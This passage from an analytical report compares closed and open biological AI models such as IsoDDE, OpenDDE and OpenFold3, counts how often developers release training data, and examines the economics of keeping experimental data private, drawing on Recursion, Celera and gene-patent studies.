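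There is also evidence against this explanation. Jaderberg said that Isomorphic had built other versions of IsoDDE, including some for its partners, and that these used different data than the version in the report. The partners' structures may therefore not have contributed to the published scores, though structures licensed from other sources could have. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2 and now runs a company built on it, doubted that private data was essential, because his own team was still making large gains with public data. Corso's business depends on open models staying competitive, while Del Alamo's employer has invested in pooling private data.

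Mohammed AlQuraishi, who leads OpenFold, thought the results on unfamiliar molecules meant that Isomorphic "must've done something pretty novel". He was inferring this from the scores and had no more access to the training data than other outsiders. Schaarschmidt described many small improvements and some large changes to the model's design.

Indirect evidence comes from researchers at KAIST, who combined what AlphaFold 3 and the three open models had each computed about a complex before producing a structure. On FoldBench's antibodies, this raised OpenDDE's score from 59.4% to 68.2%, so the models had evidently learned different things about antibodies. On unfamiliar ligands, the best combination scored 28.9%, the same as AlphaFold 3 alone. All four models seem to lack something that IsoDDE has. They share a general design and most of their experimental data, so what they lack could be in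 the design or the data.

**Computing.** Hua and colleagues plotted the antibody accuracy of six models against the estimated computing used to train them. Accuracy rose with computing, steeply at first and then more slowly. The models also differ in age, design and data, so the plot cannot isolate the effect of computing. OpenDDE, at the high end of the plot, did worst on ligands, so more computing alone does not appear to make a model better at placing them.

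Training OpenDDE took about 414,000 GPU hours, nearly five times as many as OpenFold3's final run, and would cost about $1 million at $2.50 an hour. In May 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised $2.1 billion, enough to pay for about 2,000 such runs. Thrive Capital led the round, and the other investors included Google's parent Alphabet, the Singaporean state investor Temasek and the UK's Sovereign AI Fund. Endpoints put the company's earlier fundraising at $600 million. A well-funded open project can pay for a single large training run, but Isomorphic can also afford many failed experiments, a large staff and data licences.

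The evidence suggests that IsoDDE's lead may depend less on private data for antibodies than for ligands. OpenDDE improved on AlphaFold 3's antibody predictions using public data, so at least part of IsoDDE's lead on antibodies probably did not need private structures. Public antibody structures are also fairly plentiful, and OpenDDE's developers gave them extra weight late in training. Private data remains a serious possible explanation for the lead on unfamiliar ligands, because druglike molecules are the PDB's biggest gap. But none of the three open models was built mainly to place ligands, so it is too early to conclude that public data is insufficient for that task.

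Isomorphic could largely answer the question by training IsoDDE on public data alone and publishing the score. An open model that placed half of the unfamiliar ligands correctly would also answer it.

### How long open groups have taken to catch up

| Model to match | First results | Open model that matched it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2 | November 2020 | OpenFold, June 2022 | 19 months |
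| AlphaFold 3, most tasks | May 2024 | Protenix-v1, February 2026 | 21 months |
| AlphaFold 3, antibodies | May 2024 | ESMFold2, May 2026 | 24 months |
| IsoDDE, antibodies | February 2026 | OpenDDE, July 2026, on Tamarind's most favourable test only | 5 months at best |
| IsoDDE, unfamiliar ligands | February 2026 | None in KAIST's September 2026 tests | At least 7 months |

These delays depend on the start date and on what counts as a match. Counting from July 2021, when DeepMind published AlphaFold2's code and weights, OpenFold took only 11 months. For AlphaFold 3, Tamarind Bio's *A New Best Structure Prediction Protocol* reported that another model, IntFold, had matched it on FoldBench by October 2025, which would cut the delay to 17 months. The table uses the later dates because KAIST tested those models independently.

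The table also counts each delay from the day a company chose to announce its results. Isomorphic may have had IsoDDE working long before February 2026, in which case the open groups were further behind than the table shows.

Tamarind concludes from this history that open projects eventually match and then surpass the best models. But the history consists of two cases, AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold 3, and both were unusually easy to replicate because DeepMind described them in detail in journal articles and trained them on public structures.

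Open groups know neither how IsoDDE was built nor what went into it. James Fraser, a bioengineer at the University of California, San Francisco, expected the field to need some time to catch up, and probably some hints about how Isomorphic had done it. AlQuraishi called IsoDDE an advance on the scale of an AlphaFold 4, but said the problem was that "we know nothing of the details".

A published score is still useful to competitors, who learn from it that a problem can be solved. OpenDDE's developers had little more information than this, and they made real progress on antibodies within five months. The claim that open models catch up therefore holds reasonably well where public data is good and what they lack is design or computing power. Unfamiliar ligands will be the claim's first real test in an area where the data may be missing too.

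Even a reliable two-year delay would leave users of open models behind. Protenix-v1 roughly matched AlphaFold 3 in the same month that Isomorphic announced AlphaFold 3's successor. A two-year-old model may be adequate for an academic studying how a protein works. But a small drug company competing with Isomorphic's partners, which include Novartis, Eli Lilly and Johnson & Johnson, could lose a race to develop a new drug in that time.

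### Chai Discovery's turn to closed models

Isomorphic had always reserved commercial use of its best system for itself, whereas Chai Discovery gave away Chai-1 before keeping its successor, Chai-2, proprietary. Endpoints lists Chai-2 with two other closed models, Nabla Bio's JAM and Iambic's NeuralPLexer3, as part of a trend towards secrecy among start-ups with commercially valuable research.

It is unclear whether Chai-2 is better than open models at designing new antibodies, or by how much. No shared benchmark covers the task, because each developer picks its own targets and tests the designs in its own experiments. Open models can also do some of this work. Biohub used ESMFold2 to design proteins against five targets in cancer and immunology, and between 15% and 29% of the antibody-derived designs bound in the laboratory. These rates depend heavily on the targets, so comparing them with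 another developer's would mean little.

Chai could not take back the Chai-1 weights it had already released, because the licence lets people keep using and sharing them. Similar permission proved useful recently when ByteDance's download link for the Protenix-v2 weights stopped working some time after release, for unclear reasons. Because the licence allowed copying, *Protenij*, an independent translation of the software, could offer an identical copy. *AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package* had checked a copy's digital fingerprint against the original while the link still worked. NVIDIA tells users to look for the weights in ByteDance's repository or contact the authors.

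An open model goes out of date quickly once its developer stops releasing improvements. Chai-1 predicted 16.7% of the recent antibody complexes collected by OpenDDE's developers acceptably well, compared with 51.0% for ESMFold2 and 66.4% for OpenDDE. People who had built their work on Chai-1 could switch to one of these newer models, but only because other developers had chosen to release them.

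## How common it is to release training data

Nearly half of recent biological AI models come with their training data, according to the largest count so far. Most of these models are academic, and many were trained on data that was already public. Far fewer developers of the best-known models release the data in the form they trained on, and hardly any publish new measurements with the model. OpenFold3's release is therefore unusually complete, though like most it includes no new experimental data.

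### Counts of published models

The count comes from *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, published in February 2026 by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI searched for papers on biological models released since September 2024 and found about 34,000 candidates. It used one language model to discard irrelevant papers and another to extract details, such as the training data and what the developers had released. That left 1,196 models, and researchers checked the 72 most notable by hand.

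| What the developers released | Share of models | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Inference code | 58% | 690 |
| Training data | 46% | 550 |
| Training code | 28% | 330 |
| Weights | 23% | 280 |

Twice as many biological AI models come with data as with weights. Developers of general-purpose language models tend to release weights more often than data. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 of these developers on 100 measures of transparency, and they tended to do badly on training data. The five that release weights scored higher on average than the eight that don't, but two of the five, Alibaba and DeepSeek, got only 26 and 32 points, against a mean of 41.

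Biological models are different partly because most are small. The least compute-intensive in Epoch's database took about a day to train on one GPU, so anyone with the data and a description of the method can remake the weights. The data is also often a public archive, which a developer can share with a link. Of the 1,009 models with a known training set, 159 used the PDB, 93 used the protein database UniProt and 69 used ChEMBL, a public database of how molecules behave in tests.

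Epoch's definition of open data is fairly loose. The language model that extracted the details looked for an explicit statement in the paper that the training data was public. A paper that links to the PDB would probably count the same as one that publishes 13 million processed structures, while a paper with no such statement would not count, even if it used only public archives. So the 46% could be too high or too low, and it is certainly higher than the share of models with a full release like OpenFold3's. That share is at most 23%, because a full release includes the weights.

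About one in five models in the database is a fine-tuned version of an earlier one. For these, "open data" may mean only that the small dataset used for fine-tuning is public. Of the 253 fine-tuned models, 58 started from ESM-2, a family of protein language models that Meta released in 2022. A single open release can therefore help many groups adapt a model that few of them could build.

It isn't clear whether developers are becoming more open. Epoch AI's previous database would be the natural comparison, but only 87 of its 368 entries recorded how accessible the model was, and only 62 recorded whether the training code was public, according to Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation*.

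RAND, an American research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, separately counted AI-enabled biological tools to assess the risk of misuse. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) summarises their project, which identified 1,107 tools from 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. Forty-seven of those 57 had at least one open-source part. This standard is even looser than Epoch's, because the open part could be just the code that runs the tool.

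According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the index rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", its highest level of concern, and eight of those 13 were fully open source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the rating as taking account of accessibility as well as dangerous capabilities, so a tool that anyone could download was more likely to be rated Red. The figures therefore don't show that risky tools are more open than others. Chan and colleagues add that the project found no correlation between how accessible a tool was and how useful its capabilities would be for misuse. RAND now plans to update its assessments continuously, which could eventually show whether access is widening or narrowing.

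### Fifteen prominent releases

The counts do not separate processed data from raw data, or new measurements from old ones. The table below makes both distinctions for 15 prominent models and datasets announced since 2024. "Not listed" means the developer listed other parts of the release but not that one. A dash marks columns that don't apply to a dataset.

| Area | Release | Weights | Training code | Processed training data | New experimental data | Commercial use |
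|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | AlphaFold 3 | On application | No | No | No | No |
| Structure | Boltz-1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Structure | Chai-1 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Structure | Boltz-2 | Yes | Incomplete | Incomplete | No | Yes |
| Structure | OpenFold3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Structure | ESMFold2 | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | No | Yes |
| Structure | IsoDDE | No | No | No | No | No |
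| Sequence | Evo 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sequence | ESMC | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | No | Yes |
| Sequence | AlphaGenome | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | No | Code only |
| Cells | Arc Virtual Cell Atlas | – | – | Yes | In part | Depends on the collection |
| Cells | Tahoe-100M | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cells | X-Atlas/Orion | – | – | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cells | Recursion's public image sets | – | – | Yes | Yes, under 1% of its total | Depends on the dataset |
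| Drug properties | Lilly TuneLab | No | No | No | No | Approved firms only |

The entry for Boltz-2 is inferred from the OpenFold3 Team's claim that its model is the only one near AlphaFold 3's level that others could retrain. If that is true, Boltz-2's release must have lacked something needed for retraining.

Anyone can download the weights of eight of the ten structure and sequence models, but only Boltz-1, OpenFold3 and Evo 2 came with complete processed data. Epoch found the reverse for the field as a whole. Size is probably the main reason for the difference. Few people could afford to retrain a model like OpenFold3, so its weights are useful on their own. Its training data is also large and took millions of dollars' worth of computing to make.

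None of the ten came with new measurements. In most cases the developers had none to release, because they trained on public archives. IsoDDE may be an exception, since Isomorphic has not described its training data.

### Models built on public data

A developer that trains on public archives gives away only its preparation work when it publishes its training set, because the measurements are already public. The clearest example outside protein structure is Evo 2, a model from the non-profit Arc Institute that analyzes and generates DNA sequences. Arc trained it on about nine trillion letters of DNA from every domain of life, then released the weights, the training code and the processed collection, OpenGenome2. For safety reasons, Arc left viruses that infect humans out of the collection.

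The release of ESMC, the protein language model behind ESMFold2, is less complete. Biohub's *ESMC 6B*, a page that documents the largest version, lists source code, weights and a dataset called the ESM Atlas among the released parts. According to Biohub, the Atlas covers 6.8 billion protein sequences and 1.1 billion predicted structures, while the model trained on about 2.8 billion sequences. But Biohub made the Atlas with its models, and the Atlas doesn't show which sequences ESMC trained on or in what proportions. Biohub does disclose some details of the training mix, such as cutting the share of sequences from microbial communities to 37.5% for the last 500,000 training steps. A well-funded group could probably assemble something close to the original training set, though it would have to guess some of Biohub's choices.

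The missing training set makes little difference to most users. Latent Space, a podcast on AI engineering, reports that ESMC and ESMFold2 are released under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. Biohub directs people who want to fine-tune its models to the downloadable weights.

A model trained on public data can also have restrictive terms. AlphaGenome, from Google DeepMind, predicts how a change in a person's DNA affects the activity of genes. *AlphaGenome AI Model Expands Genomic Research Capabilities* lists four large public collections, ENCODE, GTEx, 4D Nucleome and FANTOM5, among the model's training data. DeepMind launched the model in June 2025 as an online service for non-commercial research and made the weights downloadable in 2026. Google's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* puts the source code under Apache 2.0, the same licence as OpenFold3's code, but has separate terms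 for the weights. Nordic Life Science's *Google DeepMind’s new AI reads DNA’s ‘dark genome’* reports that DeepMind released the model for non-commercial use.

The terms also treat any model trained to imitate AlphaGenome as a derivative of it, including one trained on AlphaGenome's output. A drug company that wants a model it can use freely would have to train its own on the measurements, which are still available in the public collections. Many small firms lack the money and expertise to do this.

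DeepMind handled AlphaFold 3 in much the same way. Open inputs make it easier for rivals to build an open alternative, as OpenFold did, but they don't oblige developers who use them to release their own work.

The position changes when a company has assembled a collection of its own, as Profluent's decision to keep back the Protein Atlas showed.

### Cells

The cell datasets are the only entries in the table with new experimental data, and companies paid for most of it. In February 2025 Tahoe Therapeutics, a small Californian drug company then called Vevo, published Tahoe-100M. The company had treated 50 cancer cell lines with about 1,100 compounds and measured which genes were active in about 100 million individual cells. It released the results under CC0, the same terms as the PDB.

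The Arc Institute launched its Virtual Cell Atlas with two collections, Tahoe-100M and what is now called scBaseCount. At launch, the second held data on more than 200 million cells, which other laboratories had already deposited in public archives. Arc found the records and processed them all in the same way to make results from different laboratories easier to combine. This derived data saves others the same kind of work as OpenFold3's processed structures do.

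Xaira, a heavily funded American drug company, released the X-Atlas/Orion dataset in June 2025 for non-commercial use. To make it, Xaira's scientists reduced the activity of almost every human protein-coding gene, one at a time, in two common laboratory cell lines and measured the effects in eight million cells.

Companies sometimes publish expensive measurements, partly because the data can reveal little about which drugs they hope to sell. Tahoe tested its compounds on standard cancer cell lines, and Xaira covered nearly the whole genome, so neither dataset points to particular drug plans. A competitor would learn far more from a crystal structure produced in a drug project. The companies also benefit if outside researchers use the data to develop better models of cells, which the companies can then apply to their unpublished measurements.

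It is hard to say how much these releases spread the ability to build good models. Given the plateau that DenAdel and colleagues found, training on 100 million cells may not be much better than training on 10 million. Better training methods might get more out of the data, and anyone will be able to try them on Tahoe-100M.

### Drug properties

Drug developers also want to know how tightly a molecule binds, whether it dissolves, how quickly the liver breaks it down and whether it is toxic. ChEMBL is the main public source of these measurements. Much of its data comes from published papers, but companies test far more molecules than they write about.

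Lilly's TuneLab is one of the best-known recent releases in this area. Apart from IsoDDE, it is the least open entry in the table, because Lilly chooses who can use the models and keeps the original data private. The members of AISB Bind will also keep their measurements private.

Companies have several reasons not to release their measurements of drug properties. The measurements are expensive, and publishing the molecules and results would show competitors what a company is working on and which designs failed. Results from different laboratories are also hard to combine, so a company would need to describe its experiments in detail before anyone could safely add its data to ChEMBL.

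Models trained on public data can still perform fairly well, as Boltz-2's predictions of binding strength show. Several publicly funded projects are now making new binding measurements that anyone can use.

### Why Recursion publishes less than 1% of its data

Recursion, a drug company in Utah, has released parts of its data since 2019 and has been unusually frank about why. Its robots disable a gene in human cells or add a compound to them, then photograph the cells through a microscope. They run millions of these experiments a week. A model trained on the photographs can learn, for example, that a compound changes cells in the same way as disabling a certain gene, which suggests what the compound does.

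Recursion says in *Accelerating AI Drug Discovery with Open Source Datasets* that its public datasets make up less than 1% of its total data.

| Dataset | Images | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| RxRx1 (2019) | More than 100,000 | More than 300 GB | Recursion's first public set |
| RxRx3 | 2.2 million | More than 100 TB | More than 17,000 disabled genes |
| RxRx3-core (November 2024) | 222,601 | 18 GB | 736 disabled genes and 1,674 compounds |

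RxRx3-core has about a tenth of the images in RxRx3 but takes up less than one five-thousandth of the storage. Its images average about 80 kilobytes, compared with 45 megabytes in RxRx3, so Recursion must have shrunk them a great deal. This makes the dataset practical for a student with one computer, but fine detail in the original images may be lost. Recursion had counted more than 6,000 downloads of RxRx3-core by 2025.

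Oren Kraus, who works on machine learning at Recursion, says the company released RxRx3-core partly because there were no good public benchmarks. Earlier public image sets covered too few genes and compounds or had flawed experimental designs. RxRx3-core includes a test of whether a model can identify, from the images alone, which gene's protein a drug acts on. Nicola Richmond, Recursion's chief scientist for AI, argues more broadly that models of text and images became so good because huge, varied datasets were publicly available.

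Recursion also benefits from this. If a university group invents a better way to read these images, Recursion can apply the method to the other 99% of its data, which the university cannot do. A public benchmark also makes the company's style of experiment familiar to researchers it may want to hire and drug companies that may want to work with it. Recursion doesn't list these benefits among its motives, but they would make a small release worthwhile even for a company that cared only about profit.

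Recursion is just as open about why it keeps the rest. "Our data is our differentiator," it writes, and it credits the private collection with getting potential drugs into trials faster and more cheaply than the industry average. It also protected some of the value of its public data by hiding the names of most of the disabled genes when it launched RxRx3. Outsiders could train a model on the images but could not look up what happened when one of those genes was disabled. RxRx3-core is limited to the 736 genes whose names were already public.

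How well a competitor can do with 1% of Recursion's data depends on how quickly returns diminish. On the invented error curve used earlier for protein structures, error above the floor is inversely proportional to the amount of data raised to the power 0.3. If that curve applied here, the competitor would have about four times as much of that error as Recursion, since 100^0.3 is roughly 4. But if images behave like the gene-activity data in DenAdel and colleagues' study, where most models stopped improving at around 1% of the collection, the competitor might do nearly as well as Recursion. Recursion could test this by training one model on the public data and another on all its data, then publishing both scores.

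A partial release like this is useful for inventing and comparing methods. Outsiders can also use Recursion's public model, OpenPhenom, which turns each image into a list of numbers that other software can analyse. But the release was not meant to let another company reproduce Recursion's best models, so people who count open datasets should not treat it as equivalent to OpenFold3's release, which lets others reproduce OpenFold3.

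### Private models and data in the counts

The 15 releases in the table are a biased sample, because a developer that gives something away usually wants people to hear about it. IsoDDE is in the table only because Isomorphic chose to announce it. A drug company that trains a model for its own chemists has no reason to write a paper, and Epoch acknowledges that it has limited insight into such models. Epoch also left out about 165 papers that it would have had to buy individually, and the developers who published them may be less open than average.

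A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are r unpublished company models for every model in Epoch's count, and that none of them has public training data. The true share with open data is then:

share = 46% / (1 + r)

The share falls to 23% if there is one hidden model for every published one, and to about 12% if there are three. Nobody knows the actual ratio of hidden to published models. Steph Guerra, who led RAND's work on a biosecurity plan, told the news site Axios that much of the data and many of the tools from drug and biotech companies are proprietary (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, warns that closed datasets could concentrate the most powerful capabilities and make them harder for outsiders to see.

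Universities produce most of the models in Epoch's database, but companies are much more prominent among the 72 notable ones. A high rate of data sharing across the whole field is therefore weak evidence that developers share the training data for frontier models, which matter most for the concentration of capability.

Counting releases also doesn't show how much data stays private. Recursion has a "yes" in the table even though it released less than 1% of its data. The table leaves out the five drug companies that fine-tuned OpenFold3 because they released none of their structures.

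## Why firms keep data private, and who gains when data is open

Recursion and the five drug companies that fine-tuned OpenFold3 keep most or all of their data private to stay ahead of competitors. This can make sense for each company and still leave the field with worse models.

### What sharing gains and what it costs

Economists call data nonrival because one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. A thousand laboratories can train models on the same crystal structure at the same time. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, Jones and Tonetti (2019) analyzed what this means for an economy in which firms collect data from their customers and use it to improve their products.

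In a simplified version of their model, every firm uses all its own data and a share s of everyone else's. The data it has to work with is then:

D = [w + (1 − w)·s·N]·Y

Y is the data each firm's sales produce, N is the number of firms, and w is the weight on a firm's own data. With N = 10 and w = 0.5, each firm has 0.5Y to learn from if nobody shares and 5.5Y if everybody does. Full sharing gives each firm 11 times as much, without any firm collecting more data.

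Firms in the model still withhold data, because a competitor that has their data is more likely to replace them. In Jones and Tonetti's numerical example, firms sell 13% of their data to others, while selling 56% would be best for society. The shortfall hurts people about as much as a 7.5% cut in everything they consume. Jones and Tonetti chose the numbers to illustrate the forces involved, not to estimate their size in a real economy.

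The ideal share is below 100% only because customers in the model value their privacy. A crystal structure of a protein with a drug bound to it raises no such concern, so the same reasoning favours sharing all existing structures. Jones and Tonetti's preferred solution, letting customers own and sell their data, doesn't carry over to crystal structures because customers don't produce them.

Their model also leaves out the cost of producing data, which matters a great deal in biology. In the model, data is a free by-product of sales, whereas a drug company has to pay for its measurements. Suppose a company spends $10 million measuring how a set of molecules binds. The data earns the company $15 million if nobody else has it, but only $6 million if everyone does, because competitors catch up. Ten other firms would each gain $4 million from using it. Publishing the data raises the total benefit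 from $15 million to $46 million, but the company loses $4 million. If it expects to have to publish, it won't make the measurements.

The company could in principle profit by selling the data to the other ten firms, but buyers want to see data before they pay for it and may have little reason to pay once they have seen it. They could also pass on copies. A structure would also reveal the seller's target, and knowing the target may be worth more to a competitor than the atomic positions.

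Cohen and Layne (2021) explain in *Artificial Intelligence for Public Good Drug Discovery*, a report for the intergovernmental Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), that a company can patent a drug but not the measurements that led to it. Copyright also protects those measurements poorly, so until a drug emerges, secrecy is almost the only way to protect the data's value.

Companies have even less reason to publish failures. A record of molecules that did not work would help train AI models, but it would also save competitors from repeating the same experiments.

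The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who co-chaired the GPAI committee, said of firms that releasing data "hurts their competitiveness, even though it would help the overall market" (*AI-assisted drug discovery held back by private sector secrecy on datasets*, Science|Business, 2021). Academics have more incentive to share, because they earn citations when others reuse their data and most government grants now require sharing.

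### The genes that Celera sequenced first

Some of the best evidence on how much restricted data slows other people's research comes from the race to sequence the human genome. The public Human Genome Project began in 1990, and from 1996 its laboratories had to post new sequences online within 24 hours. Celera, a company led by Craig Venter, set out in 1998 to finish first. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, and the public project finished in 2003.

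Some genes therefore appeared only in Celera's data for up to two years. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, identified 1,682 such genes, about 6% of the 27,882 known, and used them to measure how Celera's restrictions affected later research.

Celera's terms were fairly mild. Anyone could look at the data, and academics could use it freely for non-commercial research. But nobody could redistribute it, and a company that wanted to sell a product based on it had to negotiate a licence. Everyone knew the same genes would be public by 2003, but drug companies still paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access because, according to Venter, they "didn't want to wait for it."

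By 2009, the average Celera gene had 1.2 publications linking it to a human trait or disease, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. About 3% of Celera genes had a commercial or clinical diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others. If Celera's genes had matched the others on both measures, there would have been about 1,400 more publications and 40 more tests.

This comparison exaggerates the effect, because part of the public project had deliberately started with genes of known medical importance, such as the one for Huntington's disease. The genes left for Celera to sequence first were less promising on average. Williams dealt with this in three ways:

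- She adjusted for how much scientists had published about each gene between 1970 and 2000. The gap shrank to between 20% and 30%.
- She compared each gene with itself before and after it became public. While Celera's restrictions applied, a gene had about 0.11 fewer publications a year, or 45% of the average, and was 8 percentage points less likely to have a known link to a trait.
- She compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. Earlier publications did not predict which group a gene would fall into, so the timing was close to random.

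The last comparison is the most convincing. Once both groups were public, scientists published about them at similar rates, but knowledge of the 2003 group stayed roughly a year behind.

In theory, a company with a promising idea could have agreed a licence with Celera. Williams suggests that negotiations often failed because they came too late. A firm that has already spent money developing a test is in a weak position to bargain over the licence it needs to sell the test. She cites a study of chemical and drug companies in which only 23% of licensing deals were made before the research. Celera also didn't know what a test would cost to develop, so it could easily ask too much.

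Williams' estimates take Celera's sequencing as given. After Celera entered the race, the public project moved its target from 2005 to 2003, so Celera's entry may have sped up the sequencing of the whole genome by more than its restrictions delayed anyone. If Celera would not have entered without the prospect of selling data, any such gain depended on the restrictions. Similarly, drug companies would not have determined many of their structures if they had been obliged to publish them.

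But a drug company's restrictions are much tighter than Celera's were. Outsiders cannot see the structures at all, and no public project is scheduled to reproduce them.

### Why gene patents had less effect

Patents apparently do not slow research as much as Celera's contracts did. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, matched the gene sequences in US patent applications to later research and commercial investment. They found that patented genes had looked more valuable than others even before they were patented, so simply comparing patented and unpatented genes would hide any harm from the patents.

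Sampat and Williams therefore compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others. Which examiner an application goes to is largely a matter of luck, so the resulting patents are a little like a random experiment. Both methods suggested that, on average, gene patents had little or no effect on later innovation.

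The most likely reason for the difference is that a patent restricts what people may do with information they can already see. An inventor has to disclose a sequence to patent it, and many academics do their research without asking for a licence. Celera's contracts controlled the data itself. Once a Celera gene entered the public database, anyone could copy it, combine it with other data and build a product on it without signing anything.

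Neither study tested this explanation directly, and others are possible. For example, companies may have ignored gene patents because they doubted that courts would uphold them. But if the first explanation is right, open access to measurements matters more for later research than who owns the rights to what comes out of it. A drug company could publish a protein's structure and keep its patent on the drug, and outsiders would get most of the benefit of open data. The company would still lose its lead on the next drug for the same protein.

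### Why drug companies pay for open models

The drug companies that keep their structures private also fund OpenFold, which gives its models away. Doing both makes sense because a model and data are complements: each is worth more to someone who has the other. A company with thousands of private structures can do little with them without a good model to fine-tune, so a free model makes its data more valuable. Anyone can use the model, but companies with private data get more out of it, as the five companies' results with OpenFold3 showed.

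The companies also wanted to avoid depending on Google. They would probably still prefer exclusive access if they could get it, according to Understanding AI, which describes the open release as a compromise with the academics who build the model. Besides money, the academics get access to donated company computers, where jobs can run for longer than the day or week that national laboratories allow. Drug companies can also test the model on private structures and report where it fails.

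An open model from a company may be a less secure alternative, because the company could later make its models exclusive. Boltz, the company behind Boltz-2, has promised to keep its models open and earn money from services such as fine-tuning. But it could earn more from an exclusive model if customers came to depend on it, and Chai Discovery has already switched from open to exclusive models. Claus Wilke, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Understanding AI that academic researchers who predict how drugs bind had also held back their code for decades in the hope of making money from it.

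As models spread, companies have more reason to compete on data. Schrödinger's chief executive, Ramy Farid, says in pharmaphorum's *The Claude effect* that the algorithms are "all open source and the same" and that anyone who claims an advantage from them is lying. This goes too far, since nobody outside Isomorphic Labs knows how IsoDDE works. Farid also has a commercial interest in the claim, because his company sells simulations that generate training data. But investors and start-ups are behaving as if he were right. Basecamp Research, for example, gathers genetic samples from more than 200 places in 33 countries for its private collection. Open models may therefore be making companies guard their data more closely.

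### A newcomer and an incumbent

A simple model helps to show how far open data can close the gap between a newcomer and an established company:

capability = D^α·K^β

D is the amount of useful experimental data, K is the amount of computing, and the exponents α and β set how much each one matters. Both exponents are below 1, so each addition helps less than the last.

Suppose everyone has 10 units of public data and an incumbent has another 20 that it keeps private. The incumbent then has three times as much data as a newcomer. If one unit is 1,000 structures, this is roughly the position of the five drug companies, which had 20,167 private structures, while the PDB has about 10,600 that contain an approved or investigational drug. Suppose also that the incumbent has ten times as much computing power as the newcomer.

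The five companies' results give a rough estimate of α. Their fine-tuning cut the share of wrong poses from 71.1% to 53.2%. If capability is measured as one divided by the error, 2.9 times as much data raised it by a factor of 1.34, which implies an α of 0.27. The true α could be lower, because newer public data may have caused some of the gain, or higher, because the PDB count leaves out early molecules similar to many of the private ones.

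The exponent varies widely between tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculated values between 0.03 and 0.14 for image recognition, where doubling the data cuts the error by only 5% or 6% on average. They also cite estimates of up to 0.35 for tasks including speech recognition and translation.

The table uses 0.3 for both α and β. The value for β is a guess.

| Change | Newcomer's data | Incumbent's data | Data ratio | Incumbent's capability relative to newcomer's |
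|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 30 | 3.00 | 2.77 |
| 20 new units of public data | 30 | 50 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| Equal computing | 10 | 30 | 3.00 | 1.39 |
| New data and equal computing | 30 | 50 | 1.67 | 1.17 |

Releasing 20 new units of data makes the newcomer 39% more capable and the incumbent 17% more capable. This narrows the gap, but the incumbent still has ten times the computing power, so it would be twice as capable even if both had the same data.

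The release would matter more if α were 0.6 and β were 0.1. It would then cut the capability ratio from 2.43 to 1.71, while equal computing would cut it only to 1.93. Placing unfamiliar ligands may be a task with exponents like these, because OpenDDE did badly on ligands despite its unusually large training run. The figures in the table may be closer to the truth for antibodies, where accuracy seems to rise with computing.

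The data ratio itself follows a simple rule. If S is the amount of public data and P is the incumbent's private data, then:

data ratio = 1 + P/S

New public data reduces the incumbent's lead but doesn't eliminate it. With P at 20, adding 10 public units lowers the ratio from 3 to 2, but lowering it to 1.1 would take 190. The incumbent can also keep collecting data, so a single release helps newcomers less than a steady supply of public data. If the incumbent adds five private units a year after a release of 20 public units, and the newcomer adds none, the ratio will return to 3 in eight years.

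The rule assumes that the new public data doesn't overlap with the incumbent's private data. If all 20 new units repeated what the incumbent already had, both sides would have 30 and the data gap would disappear. This happened to Celera when the public project sequenced the same genes. Within two years, everything Celera had to sell was available for free.

The genome was a good case for a public project to catch up with a private one, because it has a limited number of genes and both sides wanted all of them. Possible drug molecules are practically unlimited, so a public project could measure thousands of them without repeating much of what a particular company has. It also would not know which measurements the company had already made. Its data would still be useful, but would be much less likely to eliminate the company's lead.

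### What derived data changes

D in the model counts measurements, and derived data only makes those measurements more useful to a developer. If a good distillation set makes every measurement 1.5 times as useful, the newcomer's 10 units work like 15 and the incumbent's 30 work like 45. Both developers' AI models improve, but the incumbent still has three times as much effective data as the newcomer.

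Releasing derived data openly lowers the cost of entry. OpenFold's release saved a newcomer somewhere between $2 million and $15 million in data preparation. A university group with $3 million could not spend $5 million preparing data, but if the prepared data is free, it can afford several training runs the size of OpenFold3's.

Free derived data can also narrow the gap between what newcomers and incumbents can spend on computing. Suppose a newcomer has $10 million, an incumbent has $100 million, and each would have to spend $5 million on preparing data before training. The newcomer would have $5 million left for computing and the incumbent $95 million, which is 19 times as much. With free derived data, the incumbent would have only 10 times as much, because the $5 million saved is half of the newcomer's budget but a twentieth of the incumbent's.

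### Computing, laboratories and staff

Besides data, a group needs computing power. In 2021, Cohen and Layne warned that the computing for the best methods was becoming too expensive for most academic laboratories and young companies. A well-funded university group can still pay for a final training run of a co-folding model, but not for as many trial runs as Isomorphic Labs can.

Even famous academic groups depend on outside help. David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, directs the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design. The institute received a computing grant from the foundation of Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia. Stiffler (2026) reports in *UW protein institute led by Nobel winner unveils its first AI model* that the institute and Nvidia released their first jointly developed model in October 2026, which designs proteins to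 do specific jobs. Baker called the effect of the grant "transformational".

If extra computing made such a difference to one of the leading groups, a lack of it probably holds lesser-known groups back more, and they are less likely to attract that kind of gift. Whatever the foundation's motives, Nvidia has a commercial reason to support open biological models, because people need chips to run them. Nvidia can gain from open models through its chips, much as the drug companies that fund OpenFold can gain through their private structures.

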